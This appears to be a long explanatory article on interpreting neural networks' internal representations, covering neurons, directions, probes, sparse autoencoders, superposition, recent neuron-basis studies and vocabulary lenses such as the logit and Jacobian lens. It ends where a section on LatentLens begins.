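# Explaining a neural network's internal representations with concepts, examples, probes and learned dictionaries

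## What a global explanation of a representation says

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple computing elements arranged in layers. An input such as an image or a sentence enters as numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output, such as a class label or a prediction of the next word. The numbers that the layers in between compute are the network's internal representation of the input. They result from training, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good enough. They have no names or units, and no engineer assigns meanings to them. Interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, has developed several ways of describing these numbers in terms that people understand. A global description holds across many inputs. It explains what a vector of these numbers,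 or some part of it, stands for in general, not why the network gave one particular answer.

### Layers, activation vectors, neurons and directions

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) describes the simplest form of artificial neuron, which multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function, usually a nonlinear one. Neuron i computes h_i = σ(w_i · x + b_i), where x holds the previous layer's outputs, w_i holds the weights, b_i is a constant and σ is the activation function. The outputs of all n neurons in a layer form its activation vector, h = (h_1, …, h_n), so each neuron corresponds to one coordinate of that vector.

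*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses as its example InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. The network's layers have names such as mixed3b, mixed4c and mixed5b, in order from input to output. The network applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of an image, so one layer produces hundreds of activation vectors per image, each with perhaps 512 numbers. Early layers respond mostly to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water, and the final layers to things close to the output classes. A shorter Google Research post on the same work, with the same title, describes a neuron that might respond to a dog's ear and one in an earlier layer that might respond to a high-contrast vertical line.

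A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one activation vector per token at each layer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an Alibaba Cloud model with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. For a 100-token message, the model computes 2,800 vectors, or about ten million numbers. A token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different vectors after a mention of rivers and after a mention of loans.

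Any nonzero vector v with as many entries as an activation vector h defines a direction, and the projection h · v / ‖v‖ measures how far h extends along it. A neuron's activation is the projection when v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Many researchers assume that a network encodes each concept as its own vector and that an activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with vectors of two numbers. If "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" has [2.6, 1.5]. The first neuron's activation is 2.6, of which 2.0 comes from "dogs" and 0.6 from "jump". The projection onto the "dogs" direction is (2.6 × 2.0 − 1.5 × 0.3) / 2.02, or about 2.35. "Dogs" contributes 2.02 of this, and "jump" contributes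 the other 0.33 because the two directions are not quite perpendicular.

Neurons and directions both give one number per input. Here, "unit" means a neuron, a direction, or one of the dictionary features introduced below. Which kind of unit is worth describing is a separate question. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a layer may represent more concepts than it has neurons.

The descriptions usually consist of concepts. *Position* (2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. "Dog" and "past tense" are concepts in this sense. La Rosa uses a narrower definition, a set of semantically connected features that someone has annotated in a dataset, such as the wheel in pictures of cars. Under this definition, a property that nobody has annotated cannot appear in an explanation.

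### Local and global explanations

Suppose that InceptionV1 correctly classifies a photograph of a fireboat. A local explanation gives the reasons for this one output, for example that patches showing windows, a crane and water raised the score for "fireboat". A global explanation describes what the activation vectors associated with windows have in common across many images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that, in the layer mixed4d, these vectors support the class "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". Someone who had looked only at the fireboat might have wrongly called them "boat windows".

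The distinction dates back to at least 2017, when *Feature Visualization* named two main threads of research: attribution, which traces a result back to parts of the input, and feature visualization, which generates examples of what a network or one of its parts responds to. La Rosa describes a trade-off between local and global explanations. Local explanations are more precise about single predictions but may not hold for any other input, while global ones give an overview but are less reliable for an individual case.

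Global explanations can start from concepts or from examples. In a concept-level explanation, a researcher names a property, collects inputs with and without it, and checks whether a unit or a whole activation vector distinguishes the two groups. In an instance-based explanation, the researcher displays the inputs that produce a unit's largest values, or those whose activation vectors are nearest to a given one. A person or a second model then works out what these inputs share, so nobody has to name a property in advance.

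Probes are a concept-level method. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a network's activation vectors while the network stays fixed. If the classifier is linear, the direction perpendicular to its boundary can represent the concept. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) calls this direction a concept activation vector.

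Learning a dictionary does not require labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions so that each activation vector can be approximated by a sum of only a few of them. Each learned direction, together with its activation on every input, is a dictionary feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. The labels have to be added afterwards, often based on the inputs that activate each feature most.

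### From single look-ups to a global account

The nearest neighbours of one activation vector, or a visualization of it, show how the network processed a single patch or token. To explain the representation globally, a researcher has to sample many vectors, group them, and report how often the interpretation of each group is correct.

The activation atlas is a large example of the first two steps. To build it, researchers ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector per image, from a random patch. They used the UMAP algorithm to place the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. They then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an image for each average. At mixed4c, one corner of the map shows animal heads with fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground below them, which blends gradually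 into beaches and water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. Comparing maps of different layers also reveals changes that no single look-up could show. For instance, sand and water are separate at mixed4c but appear fused at mixed5b. However, an average can hide variety within a cell, and smooth paths on the plane may not correspond to smooth paths among the original vectors.

The atlas does not give the share of vectors in a cell that fit its picture. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 sampled vectors come from patches that show water. One group contains 200 vectors, 170 of them from water patches. The label "water" is correct for 85% of the group, but the group holds only 57% of the vectors from water patches. Both figures belong in the explanation, because a reader who sees only the label may assume that the group contains all the water and nothing else.

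*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models that also accept images represent image patches with vectors similar to those for words. For each patch, the researchers retrieved the five most similar vectors from a store built from 2.99 million image captions. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five corresponding words fitted the patch or the wider image. In the main experiment, they sampled 100 patches from 100 images. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of patches passed. With two older methods, EmbeddingLens and LogitLens, which take candidates from the model's own vocabulary, 32% and 24% passed. On 1,020 cases that people had also rated, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority 84% of the time. The 68% is a global result about whole layers. It shows that most patch vectors lie close to some suitable word, but it does not establish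 that any given word is the full content of a vector. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether these readings affect the models' behaviour.

### Claims about activation, decoding and use

"This part of the network represents dogs" can mean at least three things, and each of them needs different evidence.

An activation claim is about which inputs make a unit take large values. For example, the claim might be that u(x), the unit's value on input x, is high for pictures of dogs and low for most other pictures. The evidence for such a claim is a set of inputs and the unit's values on them.

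A decoding claim concerns the information in the activation vector. It holds if some simple function g, usually linear, can predict from h(x) whether x shows a dog. Decoding does not require a dog neuron, since g can combine thousands of coordinates that are each only weakly related to dogs. Conversely, a neuron that responds equally to dogs and cars activates on dogs, but its value alone is not enough to distinguish a dog from a car. Because g must be simple, the vector can also contain information that g cannot extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose output contains the information needed to identify an object, but in a format that a linear decoder cannot use.

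A use claim is causal. If it is true, changing the part of h(x) that supposedly carries "dog" should change the network's output in a corresponding way. Philosophers have made such use a condition for calling something a representation. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's 2023 criteria require that the system uses the information in the activations to perform its task. Baker and colleagues are more permissive. They distinguish representation as information, as usable information and as information in actual use, and consider each suited to different research projects and none more correct than the others.

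Decoding a concept from a representation does not by itself show that the network uses that concept. Lee and colleagues explain that a probe is trained separately from the network and may pick up a correlation that the network ignores. Similarly, the inputs that activate a feature may not show how it affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a dictionary feature in Google's Gemma-2 that activates strongly on the word "primary". Amplifying it did not make the model write coherently about anything primary, and at high strength the model mostly repeated "school". Amplifying another feature produced fluent sentences about hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most were among the hair words it promotes.

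The study by Basu and colleagues shows that the three claims need not be true together. They gave 400 short medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases to be hazardous.

- **Activation:** in a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 14, 3,695 of 16,384 features had activations significantly associated with the hazardous cases.
- **Decoding:** a linear probe on layer 23 reached an AUROC of 0.982, which means that it ranked a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time.
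- **Use:** the model's own replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. Setting the top 20 hazard features to the average level they had in correctly flagged cases changed none of these verdicts, neither for the 79 missed hazards nor for the 65 detected ones.

The last result shows that a feature can activate on hazards without giving control over the answer, but it does not show that the model makes no use of its information about hazards. Changing randomly chosen features also had no effect, so the intervention may have been too weak to influence the model. The autoencoder was also poor, with 1,455 features active on an average token, although the method is meant to keep that number small. When the researchers instead pushed the activations at layer 23 strongly along the average difference between detected and missed hazards, 19 of the 79 missed hazards were corrected.

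Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, had better controls for testing whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. They trained small language models to close nested brackets. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder tasks, but removing the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on those tasks. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one. Further tests suggested that the decoded directions help to steer this attention, so the model may still use them indirectly.

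### Why every explanation depends on reference data

All of these methods need reference data, the inputs that a researcher runs through the network to find out what a unit or vector responds to. A nearest-neighbour search needs stored vectors and the inputs that produced them, a probe needs labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder needs activation vectors to learn from. LogitLens needs no corpus because it compares a vector with the model's own weights. The model's vocabulary serves as its reference data, since its outputs can only be entries in that vocabulary.

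"This unit responds to dogs" means "among the inputs tested, this unit responds most to dogs". If those inputs include no wolves, the explanation doesn't cover how the unit responds to wolves. The activation atlas has this limit because it can show only the kinds of activation that occur in the sampled ImageNet pictures. Krojer and colleagues note a similar problem. Roughly 45 to 50% of the neighbours they retrieved are nouns, and they suspect this is partly because their captions mention objects more than actions.

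Reference data also determine which concepts a method can tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, in discussing sparse autoencoders, that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only by rebuilding activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the earlier example, if "dogs" never appeared without "jump", the data would contain only the combined vector [2.6, 1.5], with nothing to show that it was a sum. A method would need other sentences, such as ones about sleeping dogs, to separate the two concepts.

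Partial overlap also causes trouble, as in the medical study. Physicians wrote 132 of its 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of a case would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.982, so it must have picked up more than the source. Some of its success could still come from differences in writing style, and scoring the probe only on physician-written cases would remove that possibility.

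## Choosing whether to explain neurons, directions or whole vectors

A researcher who wants to explain a representation must first choose whether to describe single neurons, other directions in activation space, or whole activation vectors. Neurons are the easiest to obtain because they are already part of the network and need no extra training or labels. Finding other directions requires either labelled examples, as with a probe, or a learned dictionary. Whole vectors also need no extra training or labels, but each usually mixes several concepts. In the earlier example with vectors of two numbers, "dogs jump" was [2.6, 1.5]. The cosine of its angle with "dogs" is 0.78 and with "jump" 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction. A search for the more similar of the two would return "dogs", although "jump" is nearly as close.

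### Which coordinates are neurons

Most language models are transformers, which keep one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to this vector. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. It uses a nonlinear function to turn the token's vector into a set of activations, and a matrix called the down projection then turns these activations back into a vector the size of the residual stream.

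In language models, "neuron" usually means one of the activations inside the MLP. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the word does not suit every coordinate. Multiplying all of a model's word vectors by a random invertible matrix M, and building M⁻¹ into the weights that read them, changes every coordinate of the vectors but leaves the model's outputs the same. There is therefore no reason to expect any one of those coordinates to mean something. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately rules out such arbitrary changes of coordinates. The paper calls coordinates fixed in this way a privileged basis. In such a basis it makes sense to ask what a neuron means, although the answer may still be a mixture of concepts.

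### Why neurons fell out of favour

Early work on image models found many neurons with an obvious meaning, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. It also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known one, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

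The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The concepts' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so when one concept is present, others appear slightly present too. This interference does little harm if concepts are rare, because two overlapping ones seldom occur together.

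Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to compress a list x of n made-up features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one experiment, a network with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, had to store 20 features in five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important and ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than five.

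The simplest case has two features and one number. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the output (0.8, 0), while the input (0, 0.5) gives h = −0.5 and the output (0, 0.5). Both outputs are correct. The network fails only when both features are present. For example, the input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0). If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, they occur together on only 0.25%, so the network stores two features in one number with only occasional errors. Elhage and colleagues warned, however, that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

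Measurements on language models also discouraged work on neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two results from 2023. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started generated descriptions automatically and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a consensus that interpreting a model requires looking beyond individual neurons.

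Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents one concept as [1, 1] and another as [1, −1]. The directions are perpendicular and there are no more concepts than neurons, yet the first neuron responds equally to both concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

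Bricken and colleagues found another reason why a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several concepts. In their example, a model has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and there are four equally common concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss, the prediction error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. It adds that dictionary methods can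 find interpretable features even without superposition.

### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence and now argues that the field misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons that later neurons would read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads it. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

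A retraining experiment is stronger evidence than either example. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The number of neurons had not changed, so if a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have persisted. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. The experiment was on image models, and "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement.

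For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons can take large positive or large negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron can have two clean poles and still stand for two unrelated features, just as the number h does in the two-feature example above.

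The figures also depend on the threshold below which the researcher ignores activations. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so it seems more specific when weak activations are ignored. Considering only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. The results also depend on the tool used. An automatic tool that looked only at earlier text classified some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata regards the 90% as only a rough guide.

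### How much weak activations matter

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they hardly affect the model, but a description based on strong activations will miss any separate concepts that the weak ones carry. Suppose that a concept's direction has 400 equal entries of 0.05, giving it length 1. If each of the 400 neurons takes the value 0.05, the projection onto this direction is 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. This is as large as the projection onto a single neuron's own direction when that neuron takes the value 1. Yet any cut-off above 0.05 would discard all 400 activations and remove the whole concept.

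Anthropic's researchers had met this worry before with SoLU, an activation function they designed to discourage superposition. SoLU hurt performance until they added a normalisation step. They came to believe that this step may let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations", according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Their paper is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is one of its authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the MLP consists of many smaller networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few. For each token, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Concepts like the one in the example therefore cannot matter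 much on average in these experts. They could still have a large effect on a few rare tokens, because the loss is averaged over ordinary text.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 7.8% figure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token. The researchers had left it unchanged. When the shared expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% gives the same 2.9% rise in loss.

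The same post applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the three other families of dense models, which have no router, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. The strong activations therefore have most of the effect, but an analyst explaining how a large model handles even one token would have to describe a great many of them.

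Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens only when the analysis was limited to tokens the router sent to that expert. Grouping tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead had almost the same effect. The post does not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

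### Testing written descriptions of neurons

The ablation shows which activations matter but not what they mean. To learn what they mean, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later parts of the network use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" based on these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the researchers tested in several ways.

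The easiest test was detection, in which a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which can hide a description that is far too broad. For example, if a neuron responds only to mentions of Colorado but is described as "American place names", the judge would still be right nearly every time, because few random passages contain an American place name. Testing on passages about Utah and Kansas would reveal the error.

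Simulation is harder, because the judge has to estimate the neuron's activation token by token. Given the description "American place names", the judge would wrongly predict activity at "Utah". The researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these estimates could repair. Where the neuron is strongly active, the estimates repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired.

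A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be unlikely to lead to such text. But the test shows only that the description includes something the neuron responds to, and it may omit other things that activate the neuron.

All these results depend on the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation's power lies in predicting new situations, since unexpected behaviour is much of the reason for studying these models. The author calls for tests on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and on prompts written to get round safety training.

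### What a neuron adds to the model's output

Descriptions based on inputs cover only half of what a neuron does. Each MLP neuron has one fixed output vector, a column of the down projection. The network multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done at Anthropic, examines what these additions contribute by reading the vectors with the Jacobian lens. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes this lens as a way to find out which concepts a model represents partway through its layers.

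One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. It activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion. By this measure, the "John" neuron counts as contributing one concept, even though it is active on two unrelated subjects, hacking and Bible study. Someone who wanted to predict or change the model's next word could treat the neuron as a single concept, but a hacking detector based on it would also falsely flag text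 about Bible study.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So even a correct description of a single neuron seldom fully explains how a model recalls a fact.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already asked how many neurons a task needs. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with pairs such as "The parents", which requires "are", and "The parent", which requires "is". A circuit here is a small set of neurons that accounts for the behaviour. To test one, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and measured how far the model still preferred the correct verb:

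faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. A reverse test set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should destroy the preference for the correct verb if the circuit is complete.

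About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, came close to a perfect result on both measures. The same number of features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Earlier comparisons had favoured such features for two reasons. First, they used the MLP's output, which is not a privileged basis, whereas Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down projection. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, Arora and colleagues used a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, which closed the remaining gap.

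The experiment shows that a few neurons can handle a simple grammatical task, which people had doubted. It does not test whether each of those neurons has a single meaning. On a harder task, in which the model must get from a city to its state and then to the state capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and changed the answer by steering them.

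### What counts as one concept

Cammarata explains many mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to further, related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, so Cammarata does not regard the result as an arbitrary mixture. But the finished neuron responds both to a pair of letters and to a phrase without them, and with enough intermediate steps, almost any two things might count as related. One control would be to give the same judge randomly matched groups of inputs and see how many it also calls related.

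Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's functions by its connections rather than by the similarity of the texts, which reduces the problem. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Three researchers quoted in the news report on Cammarata's essay think the new results change little. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

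Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues still defend superposition, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026) that there is "ample evidence" that networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons. This claim is compatible with much of the 2026 work, because a neuron can have one main function when it is strongly active and also contribute weakly to the directions of many other concepts. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether those weak contributions are important enough to justify training a dictionary to find them. The ablation results suggest that the weak contributions matter little for average loss, but do not rule out that they carry concepts an analyst cares about, which may be rare.

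### What each choice commits the analyst to

An analyst who describes neurons has to work with the coordinates that the network's training produced. They must choose a cut-off for weak activations, treat positive and negative activations separately, and decide whether a description covers the inputs, the output or both. They need no labels, which helps when nobody knows in advance what to look for. When the target is known, training a classifier usually works better. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detect harmful text less well than most classifiers trained on labelled examples.

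A direction can capture a concept that hundreds of neurons share, but the analyst then has to rely on the method used to find it. A probe finds a direction only for the concept its training examples are labeled with. A learned dictionary doesn't require the analyst to choose concepts in advance, but it replaces the network's activations with an approximation. Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves an error term that nobody can interpret, and that learned features can be polysemantic too.

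A whole vector contains everything the layer holds about a token, including any concepts carried by weak activations. To explain it, the analyst has to choose a similarity measure and a set of vectors to compare it with, and the answer describes the mixture of concepts in the vector. For "dogs jump", that answer might be "dogs". To find out what the "jump" part does, the analyst would have to separate it from the rest, which requires a direction.

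## Describing an activation vector by its nearest neighbours

An analyst can describe a whole activation vector by finding stored vectors that resemble it and looking at the inputs that produced them. If a vector from an image classifier lies close to the vectors of a hundred image patches that show fur, it is probably related to fur. The description depends on the stored vectors and the measure of similarity.

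### The procedure

1. Run a set of reference inputs through the network, and store each vector r_j together with the input that produced it.
2. Score every stored vector against h, the vector that needs a description.
3. Keep the k stored vectors with the highest scores.
4. Read the inputs that belong to them, and work out what they share.

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

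cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖) = Σᵢ hᵢrᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so doubling h changes nothing. With n stored vectors, step 3 returns

N_k(h) = the k indices j in {1, …, n} with the largest cos(h, r_j)

Suppose h comes from the word "bank" in "she rowed to the bank". With k = 3, the search might return "shore" in "they walked along the shore", "bank" in "a muddy bank" and "riverside" in "a riverside path". The analyst would conclude that the vector represents the edge of a body of water and has little to do with money. A search for a unit's highest-activating inputs is similar, except that it ranks inputs by the activation of that one unit.

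The approach is older than today's language models. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) gave each word the same vector in every sentence. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, recall that cosine similarities between those vectors agreed well with people's judgements of how similar the words were. Image retrieval uses the same kind of search to find pictures that resemble a given one. Researchers in that field noticed early on that A can be among B's nearest neighbours without B being among A's. According to Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, Jégou and colleagues proposed a correction for this in 2007 that is still useful.

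### Looking a vector up in the model's vocabulary

A language model already contains two possible reference banks. Its embedding matrix holds one vector for each token it can read, and its unembedding matrix holds one for each token it can output. The embedding lens scores h against the embedding matrix by cosine similarity. The logit lens multiplies h by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with the vector from its last layer. Krojer and colleagues point out that both follow the same steps as any other nearest-neighbour search, with the vocabulary as the bank.

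The logit lens uses the inner product instead of the cosine, which makes less difference than it may seem. For a token t with output vector u_t,

h · u_t = ‖h‖ ‖u_t‖ cos(h, u_t)

The length of h is the same for every token, so it does not affect the ranking. The logit lens therefore ranks tokens by cosine similarity multiplied by the length of their output vectors, which favours tokens with long output vectors.

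The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. It shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, which can differ from what the vector at that layer represents. Krojer and colleagues applied it to a picture containing the printed word "couch". At the patch showing the word, the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of "couch".

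Common tokens also complicate the reading of a logit-lens list, because an analyst who finds "the" at the top learns more about which words are common in English than about the vector. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, gave five language models 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. For every model and collection, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 passages. The most frequent of these tokens included "the", "and" and the comma. These tokens are still sensible guesses. On one collection, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top guess was such a token and 28% of the time otherwise.

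### Correcting for changes between layers

The logit lens assumes that a vector in the middle of the network uses the same coordinates as one at the end. Suppose a middle layer represents "soccer" as (1, 0), and later layers move this information to the second coordinate, so that the output vector for "soccer" is (0, 1). If the output vector for "piano" is (1, 0), the logit lens will describe the middle layer's "soccer" as "piano".

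*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a correction that uses one linear map per layer. Each map is trained to make the predictions read from its layer match the model's final predictions. This helps predict the model's output, but doesn't necessarily help show what the layer contains. When Krojer and colleagues tried the correction on image patches in four models, the share of patches with a suitable word rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three.

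The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives its map from the model's own computation. If someone changes h slightly at layer ℓ, the vectors in the last layer change too, at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Averaging it over token positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and the lens then scores every token:

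lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. In the example above, J_ℓ would swap the two coordinates, so J_ℓ h = (0, 1) and the top token would be "soccer". If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "nine" at later layers and "seven" at still later ones. Neither number was in the sentence. In the final layers, it returned the next piece of the word instead.

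The Jacobian lens still lists only single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. It also describes only a small part of each vector. When the researchers approximated activation vectors by combining a few token directions, typically no more than 25, the combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The rest may matter to the model's computation even though no short list of words describes it.

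It is also unclear how widely the advantage over the logit lens holds. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failure to reproduce it on GPT-2, which is much older and smaller than the Claude models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some token positions add very noisy rates of change to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each group. The learned weights mostly serve to discard the groups that give poor lists.

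### LatentLens: comparing with words in context

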